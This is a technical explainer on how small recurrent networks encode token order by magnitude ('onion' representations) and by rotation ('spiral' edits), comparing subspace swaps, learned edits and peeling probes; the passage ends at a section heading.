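A decay below 0.5 is sufficient but not always necessary. At 0.6, "b d d d" fails because the three copies of d add up to 1.176 and outweigh the b. Two copies add up to at most 0.96, so "b d d" still works. Failures require an unusual cluster of repeats, which occurs in only about 2% of random nine-token sequences. A network could therefore use a somewhat slower decay with little loss of accuracy on random sequences.

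Real token vectors may not be exactly at right angles, although 30 of them would fit that way into 48 dimensions. If the cosine between any two is at most μ in absolute value, the same worst-case calculation shows that the right symbol still wins when

$$
\mu < 1 - 2\gamma
$$

At a decay of 0.4, the vectors can overlap by a cosine of just under 0.2. With a steeper decay they can overlap more, but the last tokens are stored at smaller magnitudes.

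### Why subspace swaps fail

If position changes only the magnitude of a token, no subspace can hold one position and exclude another. Let $e_b$ and $e_d$ be the vectors of tokens b and d, and let $s_j$ be the scale for position j. Suppose the base and the source differ only at position j, where the base has b and the source has d. Swapping a subspace produces the state

$$
h' = h^{b} + P\,(h^{s} - h^{b}) = h^{b} + s_j\,P\,(e_d - e_b)
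$$

Here $h^b$ and $h^s$ are the base and source states, and $P$ is the projection onto the subspace. Distributed alignment search rotates the state and selects some of the rotated dimensions, which is equivalent to choosing such a projection.

Suppose this subspace is meant to hold position 1. If the sequences differ at position 1, the swap should turn b into d, which requires $P(e_d - e_b) = e_d - e_b$. If they differ at position 2, the swap should change nothing, which requires $P(e_d - e_b) = 0$. Both can be true only if b and d have the same vector, in which case the network couldn't distinguish them. The scale $s_j$ makes no difference, because a projection keeps the same fraction of a vector whatever its length.

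Even an approximate swap fails, although the network only has to output the right symbol. Suppose the token vectors are at right angles and of equal length, and let p be the share of the squared length of $e_d - e_b$ that lies inside the subspace. After the swap, d outscores b at a given position only if p is more than one half. But p would have to be above one half for position 1 and below one half for position 2.

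This explains why single-token swaps fail at 48 and 64 units. Pair swaps involve the same contradiction, since they too have to change a token at one position and ignore the same change elsewhere. Momeni and colleagues attribute a similar failure in an LSTM that repeats English words to positions sharing directions, although in their account the directions also rotate with position. A failed swap doesn't prove that position is stored as magnitude, because swaps would also fail in other formats with overlapping subspaces. The evidence has to come from tests that predict the magnitudes themselves, such as learned edits and probes.

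The proof assumes that all channels share a single scale at each position. Csordás and colleagues allow different channels to have different scales, which weakens the argument. Suppose one channel is multiplied by 0.4 at each step to the next position and another by 0.2, and a token's vector is (1, 1). The network then stores the token as (1, 1) at the first position, (0.4, 0.2) at the second and (0.16, 0.04) at the third. The vector's direction changes from 45 degrees to 27 and then 14, so a projection can begin to separate the positions.

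If the scales differ enough, a position has scale 1 in some channels and 0 in the rest, which makes it a slot. Slots and onions are therefore the two ends of a range of formats. The 64-unit network should lie near the onion end because its gates close at the same time, but the gate plot alone doesn't show how much its directions vary.

### Order of access and numerical precision

Unlike slots, an onion state does not give the network direct access to every token, because a token becomes the largest only after the network has removed all the tokens before it. Csordás and colleagues leave open whether this format would be useful in models trained on more complex tasks.

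Peeling also lets errors spread. If the network outputs d instead of b at the first step of "b d b c", it subtracts d at full scale and leaves b untouched. The memory then contains 1.16 of b and −0.6 of d, so the next output is b, and d is too low to be output again.

Even when every output is correct, the subtractions have to be accurate. At a decay of 0.4, the seventh token has a magnitude of only 0.004. A 1% error in removing the first token leaves 0.01 of it behind, more than twice the seventh token's magnitude. A GRU's gates also shrink the old content whenever a new token arrives. With the gate schedule above, the first token's final weight is 1 in a one-token sequence, 0.714 in a two-token sequence and 0.600 in a nine-token sequence. The network can't subtract the same amount every time, so it needs some information about the length.

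Numerical precision limits how long the sequence can be. At a decay of 0.4, each additional token requires about 1.3 more bits of precision to be stored alongside the largest one. The ninth token's magnitude is about 1,500 times smaller than the first's, a range of 10.6 bits. Csordás and colleagues used bf16, a 16-bit number format that keeps 8 significant bits. In a channel whose value is close to 1, rounding would erase the eighth and ninth tokens, whose magnitudes are 0.0016 and 0.0007.

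They nevertheless report that their networks learned onion representations easily at this precision. They suggest this works because many channels store the same information and act as an ensemble. This is plausible, since bf16 has finer steps near zero, so a channel where the early tokens happen to contribute little can still record the late ones. A slower decay would also help. With a decay factor of 0.6, the ninth token still has a magnitude of 0.017, which is large enough to survive rounding when added to a value of 1. Csordás and colleagues say it is unclear how much an onion representation can hold.

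### Recurrent memories with decaying weights

A theory does exist for a related kind of memory. Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2018), in *A theory of sequence indexing and working memory in recurrent neural networks*, analysed networks that add each new symbol to a state that shrinks at every step. In the simplest case, without noise or a non-linear activation function, the update is

$$
x(m) = \lambda W x(m-1) + \Phi\, a(m)
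$$

Here $a(m)$ selects the m-th symbol, Φ holds a random vector for every symbol, and λ is a decay factor between 0 and 1. The matrix W rearranges the state without changing its length, for example by permuting its entries. To read the symbol from K steps ago, one undoes K rearrangements, compares the result with every symbol's vector, and picks the best match. The other stored symbols add noise to this comparison.

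The accuracy depends on how far the correct symbol's average score lies above that of a wrong one, measured in standard deviations of the noise. For a sequence of M symbols in N neurons, this sensitivity is

$$
S(K) = \lambda^{K} \sqrt{\frac{N(1-\lambda^2)}{1-\lambda^{2M}}}
$$

As λ approaches 1, the sensitivity approaches $\sqrt{N/M}$ for every symbol, which is 2.67 with 64 neurons and nine symbols. With λ = 0.4, it is 7.3 for the newest symbol, 2.9 for the one before it and 0.005 for the oldest, which is therefore almost impossible to read.

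For a sequence of fixed length, Frady and colleagues conclude that decay has no benefit and that λ should be as close to 1 as possible. Decay is useful only when the input never ends, because older symbols then have to fade to make room for new ones. This conclusion does not count against onion representations, because it depends on W. In Frady and colleagues' networks, the number of times W has rearranged a symbol marks its position, so unequal magnitudes only make some symbols harder to read. Without W or decay, the state would be an unordered sum. An onion representation has no rearrangement, so it needs unequal magnitudes to store the order.

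The direction of the decay also differs, because the newest symbol is the strongest in these networks. Frady and colleagues say in a footnote that if λ were above 1, older memories would grow exponentially and be easier to read than recent ones, but the network's activity would explode unless something normalised it. The closing gates of a GRU produce much the same effect without the explosion. They make each token 2.5 times as large as the one after it, as λ = 2.5 would, but the state stays between −1 and 1 because it is a weighted average of the candidates.

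The theory's formulas don't apply directly to an onion, since they assume that W makes the same symbol look unrelated at different positions, but they are still useful for comparison. With an alphabet of 27 symbols and no decay, Frady and colleagues find a maximum capacity of nearly 0.4 bits per neuron, and for large alphabets it exceeds 0.5. A nine-token sequence in the repeat task contains 44 bits, which is 0.69 bits per unit in a 64-unit GRU and 0.92 in a 48-unit one.

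For nine symbols from an alphabet of 30 and a network of 64 neurons, the accuracy formula gives about 72% per symbol. If errors were independent, only about 5% of such sequences would be entirely correct. These figures are rough because the formula is an approximation for longer sequences, but the trained 64-unit GRU repeats 97% of its mixed-length test sequences perfectly.

The GRU's advantage more likely comes from removing each token before it reads the next than from better token vectors. *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (Frady, Kleyko and Sommer, 2017) describes networks that read every symbol from the full sum, with all the others still present as noise. In that paper, a network that learned its code did no better than the random codes.

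Later work by the same group supports the idea that subtraction increases capacity. Kleyko, Bybee and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Decoding of Compositional Structure in Holistic Representations*, compared ten ways of decoding a sequence from a single vector of 500 entries. One method decodes the symbol with the highest confidence, subtracts it and repeats with what remains. Communications engineers use the same principle to separate overlapping messages, and call it successive interference cancellation or "onion-peeling". The vectors in this study contain every symbol at equal strength, so the decoder has to determine which to remove first, whereas in an onion representation the magnitudes determine the order.

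The best methods combined this kind of subtraction with techniques that estimate all the symbols at once. They reached 1.40 bits per dimension with an alphabet of 5 symbols, 1.34 with 15 and 1.26 with 100, compared with earlier records of 1.20, 0.85 and 0.60. The small GRUs need fewer bits per dimension than that, although their decoding is much simpler.

Kleyko and colleagues also found that when too many of the initial guesses were wrong, subtracting them added noise and accuracy fell sharply. Removing one symbol at a time, starting with the most certain, made the decline more gradual. Clipping the entries of the stored vector to a limited range made some subtraction methods less accurate than reading each symbol just once, because those methods are designed for a vector that is a plain sum. A GRU avoids the clipping problem because it applies tanh to each candidate before adding it to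 the state, and doesn't clip the sum itself.

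## Editing and reading the hidden state by magnitude

If a small GRU marks position by magnitude, an experimenter should be able to replace one stored token by subtracting its vector at the scale for its position and adding the new token's vector at the same scale. Csordás and colleagues tested this by training an edit of that form. They also trained a probe that reads the whole sequence out of the state by peeling. Both work well on the small networks, where subspace swaps fail.

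### The onion edit

To replace the token at position j, the edit changes the final hidden state h as follows:

$$
\begin{aligned}
s_j &= g \odot \gamma^{\,j} + \beta\, j + b &&\text{(scale for position } j)\\
h' &= h + s_j \odot \big(E[\text{new}] - E[\text{old}]\big) &&\text{(edited state)}
\end{aligned}
$$

E is a table with a vector of N numbers for each of the 30 symbols. g, γ, β and b are vectors with one value per channel, so each channel has its own scale at each position. The exponential term is the main component, and the other two let the scale depart somewhat from a pure exponential.

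The formula can't move content from one channel to another, so it doesn't allow the kind of rotation that Momeni and colleagues found in their LSTM.

The table E is separate from the GRU's table of input vectors. A GRU passes each input vector through the candidate's weights and a tanh before writing to the state, so the vector it writes for b need not resemble the input vector for b. Csordás and colleagues therefore learned E from scratch.

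Training adjusts only E and the four scale vectors, while the GRU stays frozen. The GRU reads a sequence from its training data. The experimenters then choose a random new token for one position and edit the final state, and the GRU decodes the result. The target is the original sequence with that one token replaced. An edit counts as a success only if the whole output matches the target.

The edit has about as many adjustable parameters as the subspace swap. At 48 units, the edit's table and scales contain 1,632 numbers, while the swap has 1,608, consisting of 1,128 rotation angles and 480 assignment scores. At 64 units, the edit has 2,176 and the swap has 2,656. If the edit does better, it isn't because it has more parameters to fit. However, the experimenters supply the old token for the edit, while a subspace swap can overwrite the old content without that information.

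### One replacement in numbers

The earlier hand-built example, "b d b c", has scales of 1, 0.4, 0.16 and 0.064. The formula gives these scales if every channel has g = 2.5 and γ = 0.4, with β and b at zero.

To change the second token from d to c, the edit subtracts 0.4 from the amount of d in the state and adds 0.4 to the amount of c. The table compares this edit with two others that use the wrong scale.

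| | b | d | c | Output after peeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original state | 1.16 | 0.4 | 0.064 | b d b c |
| Edit at scale 0.4 (position 2) | 1.16 | 0 | 0.464 | b c b c |
| Edit at scale 0.16 (position 3) | 1.16 | 0.24 | 0.224 | b d c b |
| Edit at scale 1 (position 1) | 1.16 | −0.6 | 1.064 | b c c c |

All three edits change the state in the same direction, but only the one with the right magnitude works. It produces exactly the state that this model would have reached by reading "b c b c". At 0.16, too much of d remains, so d still comes out second and the later tokens change places. At 1, there is so much c that peeling can't remove it, and c fills the rest of the output.

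### Results in the small networks

| Exact-match accuracy | N = 48 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Best subspace swap (pairs of tokens) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Onion edit | 0.83 | 0.87 |

The onion figures are means over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.03 at both sizes. Pair swaps are the right comparison because they also change one token at a time. A small part of the onion score may come from edits that change nothing, because the new token matches the old one about 3% of the time if the experimenters draw it from all 30 symbols.

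Csordás and colleagues say in their introduction that the edit works with about 90% accuracy, which rounds up the results for the small networks. The figure is closer if one allows for the errors the networks make anyway, since 0.87 is about 90% of 0.97. The average over all six network sizes is also about 90%.

The formula may cause some of the remaining failures, because the scale depends on the position but not on the length of the sequence. Under the gate schedule from the previous section, the first token ends up with a weight of 0.616 in a four-token sequence and 0.600 in a nine-token one. A compromise scale of 0.608 would make the new token 0.008 too large in the nine-token sequence. This error is small compared with the first token's weight but larger than the sixth token's weight of 0.006, so it could displace the sixth token.

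An edit also changes only one term of the sum. The old token may have affected how the GRU stored later tokens, through the gates and candidates, and the edit leaves those effects in place. An accuracy of 0.87 suggests that these effects are usually too small to change the output.

Csordás and colleagues ran a control to find out whether the scale needs to be this flexible. They fixed γ and β at 1, and accuracy fell to 21%, apparently in the 64-unit network. Setting γ to 1 makes the exponential term constant. Setting β to 1, if one takes the printed formula literally, leaves

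$$
s_j = j + (g + b)
$$

The control still allows the scale to rise or fall linearly with position, but not to shrink by a constant factor at each position, which the onion account requires.

A score of 21% is roughly what one would expect from an edit that works at only one position. If edits are spread evenly over sequences of four to nine tokens, each of the first four positions is edited about one time in six, and the score rises slightly because the new token sometimes equals the old one. Most of the edit's success therefore depends on a scale that follows a curve. This is good evidence that magnitude matters in the small networks, although the same edit also works on large networks with slots.

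### The onion probe

The edit starts from a known sequence. The onion probe has to recover the sequence from the final state $h_L$, which it does by peeling:

$$
\begin{aligned}
r_1 &= h_L\\
\hat y_j &= \arg\max\, c(r_j) &&\text{(name the dominant token)}\\
r_{j+1} &= r_j - s_j \odot E[\hat y_j] &&\text{(remove it)}
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $r_j$ is what remains of the state before step j, and c is a small classifier with one hidden layer. The scale $s_j$ has the same form as in the edit. The probe outputs the most likely token, subtracts that token's vector scaled by $s_j$, and applies the same classifier to what is left.

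The classifier has to recognise a token at very different magnitudes, so Csordás and colleagues included layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size and makes a d stored at small magnitude look much like one stored at large magnitude. They found that the classifier also worked without it but learned far more slowly.

The probe is in one respect a harder test of the token vectors than the edit. The edit uses only differences between vectors, so an error shared by every vector in E would cancel out. The probe subtracts whole vectors, so the same error would build up from step to step.

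Signal processing has a similar procedure called matching pursuit, which selects the best-matching vector from a dictionary, subtracts it and repeats. In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa and colleagues (2025) built matching pursuit into a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a state as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Ordinary sparse autoencoders select all their vectors in a single pass, and Costa and colleagues cite onion representations as one of the findings that this method may not suit.

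They also explain how such a loop can recover features that no single linear map can. Each step applies a linear projection to the remainder, but the remainder depends on which vectors the earlier steps selected, and that selection is not a linear function of the original state. The onion probe is non-linear for the same reason, and its classifier also has a non-linear hidden layer.

Matching pursuit and the onion probe differ in how much they subtract. Matching pursuit removes everything it finds along the chosen direction. For the state encoding "b d b c", it would remove all 1.16 of b at the first step, then find d and c, and miss the second b. The onion probe subtracts 1, the scale for the first position, and leaves 0.16 of b for the third.

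### Five probes on the same states

Csordás and colleagues compared the onion probe with four others, all trained on the final states of frozen GRUs. The linear probe maps the state to scores for every symbol at all nine positions, and the multilayer probe adds a hidden layer. The other two are GRUs that start from the final state and output one token at a time. One receives each token it produces as its next input, like the original network, and the other does not.

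| Probe | N = 48 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, all positions at once | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Multilayer, all positions at once | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| GRU without feedback | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Onion probe | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| GRU with feedback | 0.97 | 0.98 |

These scores must count whole sequences, because guessing single tokens at random would already give 0.03. A probe can therefore score low even when it reads many tokens correctly. For example, a probe that got 57% of tokens right, with independent errors, would score about 0.04 on sequences of four to nine tokens. In an onion state, the errors wouldn't be independent. A linear probe should be able to read the first token, since the GRU's own linear output layer reads it correctly, but it can't read the later ones.

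The GRU with feedback is mainly a check that a new decoder can learn the task. At 48 units it does slightly better than the original network, which correctly repeats 95% of its test sequences, so the state may contain a little more information than the original network uses.

The difference between the two GRU probes is the clearest evidence that a decoder has to remove one token before it can read the next. Both probes start from the same states and produce their output step by step, but at 64 units, feeding back the produced token raises accuracy from 0.25 to 0.98, so having several steps isn't enough. Without feedback, the GRU would have to identify and remove the dominant token in a single update, using only its gates and candidate state.

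A more powerful classifier doesn't make up for the missing subtraction. The multilayer probe, which has a hidden layer, scores 0.04, compared with 0.97 for the onion probe. The onion probe does nearly as well as the GRU with feedback, though its updates to the state are much more restricted. It can only subtract one of 30 vectors, at a scale that depends only on the position.

Csordás and colleagues conclude that decoding an onion representation without feedback is "impossible", which is too strong as a general claim. The onion probe gets no tokens from outside, since it computes each token from the state and uses its own answer for the subtraction. One could therefore unroll its nine steps into a deep network that maps the state directly to the sequence. The comparison does show that shallow probes and a GRU without feedback failed to learn this computation, while a decoder that explicitly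 subtracts each token learns it well.

### A feature space for the onion

Together, the edit and the probe let us treat each position of an onion state as a separate feature. Subspace swaps use a rotation to convert the hidden state into features and back, but the conversion doesn't have to be linear. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, allows any invertible function. *Causal Abstraction* suggests that non-linear functions will be necessary wherever the linear representation hypothesis fails, and gives normalising flows (neural networks that are invertible by design) as an example.

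Csordás and colleagues build their function from the onion probe. It converts a state h into L token vectors and a remainder:

$$
\mathcal F(h) = \big(E[\hat y_1],\, \dots,\, E[\hat y_L],\; r\big), \qquad r = h - \sum_{j=1}^{L} s_j \odot E[\hat y_j]
$$

The tokens $\hat y_1, \dots, \hat y_L$ are the probe's answers, and r is whatever is left after the last subtraction. The remainder can hold information other than the tokens, such as the length of the sequence. To convert the features back, one adds the token vectors to the remainder at their proper scales:

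$$
\mathcal F^{-1}(f_1, \dots, f_L, r) = r + \sum_{j=1}^{L} s_j \odot f_j
$$

In the paper, the sum in the remainder starts at j = 2. It has to start at 1, or the inverse would add the first token a second time.

Csordás and colleagues call the inverse approximate because the probe makes mistakes. They report its accuracy as 98% in the text but 0.97 for 64 units in their table. They compare the resulting error to the reconstruction loss of a sparse autoencoder. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) note in *RAVEL* that a sparse autoencoder is truly invertible only if this loss is zero.

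The onion features include the remainder, so the comparison doesn't quite hold. Converting a state to features and back returns the original state even if the probe misreads a token, because the inverse adds back exactly what the conversion subtracted. If the probe reads "b d b c" as "b c b c", the remainder contains 0.4 of d and −0.4 of c, and adding the four token vectors to it restores the original amounts.

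The mistake matters when someone edits a feature. Replacing the second token with b would remove 0.4 of c, although the stored token is d. The state would still contain all of d, and c would fall to −0.336. The probe's errors therefore assign the wrong token to a position without losing any of the state. The probe may also misread an edited state, in which case it would return different features from the ones used to build that state.

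The point of the construction is that an experimenter can intervene on the positions independently. *Causal Abstraction* requires two things of such features. Changes to different features must give the same result in either order, and a second change to the same feature must override the first. Onion edits satisfy both. Changes to positions 1 and 3 are separate additions, so their order doesn't matter. Changing position 2 from d to a and then from a to c has the same effect as changing it directly from d to c:

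$$
s_2 \odot (E[a] - E[d]) + s_2 \odot (E[c] - E[a]) = s_2 \odot (E[c] - E[d])
$$

These facts follow from the arithmetic and would hold for any table of vectors. Only the experiments test whether the features correspond to what the GRU uses, and those experiments changed one token at a time.

### The edit as an interchange intervention

Csordás and colleagues tested the slots of the large networks with interchange interventions, which replace a slot's value with the value from a run on another input. The onion edit adds and subtracts learned vectors instead, but the two operations give the same result in the onion's feature space.

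Let the base sequence be $a_1, \dots, a_L$, with final state $h^a$, and let the source sequence be $b_1, \dots, b_M$. The source can have a different length, as long as it reaches position j. An onion interchange converts both final states to features, replaces the base's feature for position j with the source's, and converts the result back. If the probe reads both sequences correctly, the replaced feature changes from $E[a_j]$ to $E[b_j]$, and all the others stay as they were. The new state is therefore

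$$
\begin{aligned}
h' &= r^a + \sum_{k \neq j} s_k \odot E[a_k] + s_j \odot E[b_j]\\
&= \underbrace{r^a + \sum_{k=1}^{L} s_k \odot E[a_k]}_{h^a} \; + \; s_j \odot \big(E[b_j] - E[a_j]\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

The second line adds and subtracts the base's token at position j, which completes the sum for $h^a$. The remaining terms are the onion edit, with $b_j$ as the new token.

One successful edit thus implies that many interchanges succeed. If changing the second token to c works for some base sequence, an interchange also works from any source that has c in second place and that the probe reads correctly. There are 30⁸ such sources of length nine, about 656 billion, and they all produce the same edited state.

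An onion interchange uses the source's state only to identify which token it holds, then inserts the standard vector for that token from the table E, which the experimenters trained and which is not part of the GRU. The rest of the source does not affect the inserted vector. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that this is a real difference from the subspace swaps, which copy numbers that the GRU computed while reading the source. If the GRU had written c a little more weakly than usual because of the tokens before it, a subspace swap would carry that over.

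Huang and colleagues explain that most conceivable interventions set part of a network to a value that no input would ever produce, so the network's response is weak evidence of how it normally works. Taking the value from a real run avoids this problem. The onion edit has no such safeguard, because its training rewards any vectors and scales that lead to the right output, whether or not the GRU would produce them itself.

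## The view that direction also turns with position

Under the onion account, a token's direction should not depend on its position. Momeni and colleagues tested this in a network that repeats English words. Magnitude fell with position, as the account predicts, but direction changed too. The same speech sound produced almost perpendicular vectors near the start and near the end of a word. The researchers propose a spiral hypothesis, in which position sets both a vector's length and how far it has turned.

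### The word-repeating network

To study speech errors, Dager, Sobczyk and colleagues (2025) trained the network in *A Neural Model for Word Repetition*. It reads a word as a sequence of phonemes, the sounds that distinguish one word from another, and then outputs the same phonemes in order. It has to store the order because words such as "gum" and "mug" contain the same three phonemes. The training data covered the 30,000 most frequent English words, with common words appearing more often than rare ones.

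As in the repeat task, all information about the input has to pass through one final state, and each phoneme the network produces becomes its next input. But here the network uses separate weights to read the word (the encoder) and to write it (the decoder). English is also much more regular than random tokens. For example, a word can start with "pl" but not with "lp", and a decoder can use such regularities to make up for imprecise storage.

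The network has 128 units, the smallest size at which it repeated every training word correctly. It also repeated 97.25% of 400 pseudowords, invented words such as "quab" that follow English sound patterns, so it can't be relying only on a memorised list. Its errors on pseudowords began at a length of seven phonemes.

The units are LSTMs, which carry two vectors from step to step where a GRU carries one:

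$$
\begin{aligned}
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot u_t &&\text{(cell state)}\\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t) &&\text{(output vector)}
\end{aligned}
$$

The forget gate f sets how much old content stays in the cell state c, and the input gate i sets how much of the candidate u enters it. The output gate o sets how much of the cell state passes into the hidden state h. All gate values lie between 0 and 1. Momeni and colleagues joined c and h into a single state z of 256 numbers.

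### The contribution of one phoneme

To isolate what a phoneme adds, they subtracted the state before it from the state after it:

$$
\Delta z_i = z_i - z_{i-1}
$$

The difference for the third phoneme of "plant" is the state after "pla" minus the state after "pl". If the network used a pure onion format, these differences would shrink from one position to the next, and all the differences for a given phoneme would point in the same direction.

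On average, the differences are longest at the first position and shrink from there. Three untrained encoders with the same architecture and random weights showed no such decay, so the network learned it rather than getting it from the LSTM architecture. Direction also carries information about token identity. Two consonants, or two vowels, tend to produce positively aligned differences, while a consonant and a vowel produce differences nearly at right angles to each other.

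The onion account fails when one compares the same phoneme at different positions. If only its magnitude changed, the cosine between its differences at any two positions would be close to 1. Momeni and colleagues found that the cosine was high for neighbouring positions but fell towards zero as the positions got farther apart.

The onion edit of Csordás and colleagues allows some drift in direction, because its channels can decay at different rates. But as long as all the scales are positive, every channel keeps its sign, so the cosine between two copies of a token can't be negative. The copies can be nearly at right angles only if they lie in largely different channels, which would amount to slots, or if some channels change sign between positions.

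The measurement has a weakness, though, because the change in state includes more than the new phoneme. For the cell state, the LSTM's update equation gives

$$
\Delta c_t = i_t \odot u_t - (1 - f_t) \odot c_{t-1}
$$

The first term is what the network writes, and the second is what it erases of the earlier phonemes. The same phoneme can therefore produce different changes depending on the phonemes before it, which also affect the candidate and the gates. Random differences of this kind would tend to lower the cosine for all pairs of positions, whereas the measured cosine depends on the distance between them. Even so, Momeni and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish a systematic rotation from the influence of surrounding phonemes by geometry alone, so they turned to edits.

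### The spiral edit

The spiral edit has the same form as the onion edit, but its scale for position p rotates as well as decays:

$$
\begin{aligned}
s(p) &= \mathrm{softplus}(g) \odot \sigma(\gamma)^{p} + b &&\text{(decaying scale)}\\
\phi(p) &= R(p)\, s(p) &&\text{(rotated scale)}\\
z' &= z + \phi(p) \odot (x_{\text{new}} - x_{\text{old}}) &&\text{(edited state)}
\end{aligned}
$$

Softplus turns any number into a positive one, and σ keeps the decay factor between 0 and 1, so each channel's scale falls steadily towards a baseline b. The matrix R(p) groups the 256 entries of the scale into 128 pairs and turns each pair by an angle $p\,\omega_i$, where p is the position and $\omega_i$ is that pair's own speed. Momeni and colleagues took this construction from rotary position embeddings, which many transformers use to mark token positions.

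A state with two channels is enough to show the effect. In this example, the scale starts at 1 in both channels and halves at each position, the baseline is zero, and the rotation adds 30 degrees per position. The last two columns give the direction of the edit for two phoneme differences.

| Position | Scale before rotation | Angle | Scale after rotation | Edit for difference (1, 1) | Edit for difference (1, 2) |
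|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 30° | (0.366, 1.366) | 75° | 82° |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.5) | 60° | (−0.183, 0.683) | 105° | 98° |
| 3 | (0.25, 0.25) | 90° | (−0.250, 0.250) | 135° | 117° |
| 4 | (0.125, 0.125) | 120° | (−0.171, 0.046) | 165° | 152° |

For the difference (1, 1), the edit halves in length and turns by exactly 30 degrees from each position to the next, so the edits at positions 1 and 4 are at right angles. Without the rotation, all four edits would point at 45 degrees.

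For (1, 2), the edit turns unevenly, by about 15, 19 and 35 degrees, because R(p) rotates the scale and not the phoneme difference. The multiplication that follows still treats each channel separately, so this edit, like the onion edit, can't move content from one channel to another. A difference of (1, 0) stays on its axis and can only grow, shrink or change sign. In the printed formula, the scale in each channel follows a wave that fades with position, and the waves in different channels have different speeds. Momeni and colleagues describe this loosely as the direction of a phoneme rotating with position.

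The rotation matters most where the scale has decayed almost to its baseline. In the example, where the baseline is 0.2, the unrotated scale is 0.216 at position 7 and 0.208 at position 8, a difference of only 4%, so an edit that uses it is almost the same at both positions. The rotated scale still turns by another 30 degrees between them.

The LSTM's equations limit how such a turn can arise. The forget gate multiplies each channel of the stored content by a number between 0 and 1, so it can change a stored phoneme's direction but can't reverse the sign of any channel. Any sign change must happen when the network writes the phoneme. The candidate depends on the previous output vector as well as the current phoneme, so the network can write the same phoneme differently at different positions.

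In Frady and colleagues' networks, by contrast, a stored symbol keeps moving. *Selective Rotary Position Embedding* (2025) also combines rotation with decay in recurrent models, but its rotation marks relative position and its decay discards old content. In a spiral, rotation and decay both mark position.

### Results of the edits

For each test, Momeni and colleagues took a training word, chose a position at random and replaced its phoneme with another. Changing the vowel of "plant", for example, gives "plint". They ran the edits in both directions, from the real word to the altered one and back. The network repeated every sequence correctly before any edit, so a failure must come from the edit. As before, an edit counts as a success only if the whole output matches.

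| Target | Subspace swap, one position | Subspace swap, two positions | Onion edit | Spiral edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudoword | 0.000 | 0.173 | 0.631 | 0.723 |
| Real word | 0.102 | 0.227 | 0.901 | 0.927 |

The spiral edit is the most accurate in both directions and eliminates about a quarter of the onion edit's failures in each. The two edits do about equally well at the first few positions, but from position 4 onward the onion edit gets sharply worse while the spiral edit declines gradually. These later positions are where a second signal for position should help.

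Subspace swaps fail much as they did in the small GRUs, but both the onion and the spiral account predict this.

Pseudoword targets are the stricter test because a decoder trained on 30,000 words may produce a familiar word from a state that only roughly encodes it, which would make an edit look more precise than it is. When Momeni and colleagues used real words as both source and target, the scores barely distinguished the two accounts, with 0.996 for the spiral edit and 0.994 for the onion edit. Even swapping a single position's subspace scored 0.568 on real words, though it never produced the right pseudoword.

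Momeni and colleagues also tested how far the edits depend on specially trained phoneme vectors. In one version, they fixed each phoneme's vector at the tanh of the average change that phoneme caused in the encoder, and trained only the scales. The spiral edit still reached 0.62, against 0.57 for the onion edit. Training the vectors as well raised these scores to 0.72 and 0.63. Most of the spiral edit's success therefore doesn't depend on specially trained vectors.

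The scores depend on how training starts. When the phoneme vectors began as copies of the network's own input vectors, the spiral edit scored 0.807 instead of 0.720. That difference is about as large as the gap between the spiral and the onion. Momeni and colleagues used the same starting vectors for both methods, so the comparison is fair, but the exact size of the gap between them means little.

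### Whether the rotation explains the improvement

The spiral edit's scale has 896 parameters and the onion edit's has 1,024, so the spiral edit's advantage doesn't come from having more parameters. To isolate the effect of the rotation, Momeni and colleagues added it to both kinds of scale and measured accuracy on pseudoword targets.

| Scale | Without rotation | With rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Pure decay | 0.64 | 0.72 |
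| Onion (decay plus a linear term) | 0.65 | 0.62 |

They conclude that rotation helps only when it acts on a steadily decaying scale. They think the linear term already makes the onion's direction drift, and that adding a rotation makes the formula too flexible.

This result is hard to interpret because the rotated onion scale includes every spiral as a special case. Setting its linear term to zero and restricting its decay gives the spiral formula, so the rotated onion scale can express any edit that scored 0.72, but training didn't find one. A formula's score depends partly on how easily training can fit it, and the figures in this comparison come from single runs. The improvement from 0.64 to 0.72 is still good evidence that the rotation captures something real, because pure decay with a rotation has more parameters than pure decay alone but is the easier of the two rotated forms to fit.

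Momeni and colleagues also plotted the learned scales. In the spiral edit, the scale shrinks and turns steadily with position, but the formula nearly guarantees this. Another edit is more informative because it learns a separate scale for each position, with no formula linking them. Its scales also turn.

Momeni and colleagues argue that the benefit of rotation can't come from the surrounding phonemes, because the edits receive only the position and the two phonemes. This rules out effects specific to one word, but not effects of typical context. English words have characteristic beginnings and endings, so the phonemes that usually precede a given sound differ between position 2 and position 7. A scale that depends on position could absorb the average effect of that difference. Random sequences would avoid this problem, because the earlier tokens have the same statistics whatever comes next.

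### Sound patterns and the cell state

Some pseudowords are easier to write into the state than others. A random replacement often produces a sequence that no English word could contain. When Momeni and colleagues excluded such cases, accuracy rose.

| Pseudoword targets included | Accuracy of the spiral edit |
|---|---|
| All | 0.722 |
| Only consonant–vowel patterns seen in training | 0.743 |
| Only pairs of phonemes seen in training | 0.772 |
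| Only triples of phonemes seen in training | 0.866 |

Adding the consonant–vowel rule to the rule about triples changed nothing, presumably because familiar triples already follow familiar consonant–vowel patterns.

Momeni and colleagues infer that the statistics of English shape the code for position, but the decoder could also be responsible. Although it can repeat unfamiliar sequences when the encoder supplies the exact state, an edit supplies only an approximation, and the decoder may tolerate errors better when the intended sequence sounds like English. The test can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, accuracy on random tokens doesn't reliably predict how well an edit will work on language.

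The code sits almost entirely in the cell state. In a test on legal sequences only, using the edit with separately learned scales, accuracy was 0.899 when both vectors were changed, 0.888 when only the cell state was changed, and 0.000 when only the output vector was changed. This follows from the LSTM's equations. The decoder computes a new output vector at every step, so the encoder's last output vector directly affects only the first step, while the cell state carries its content forward. Editing one vector would therefore have been enough for this network, as in a GRU.

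### Recordings from the brain

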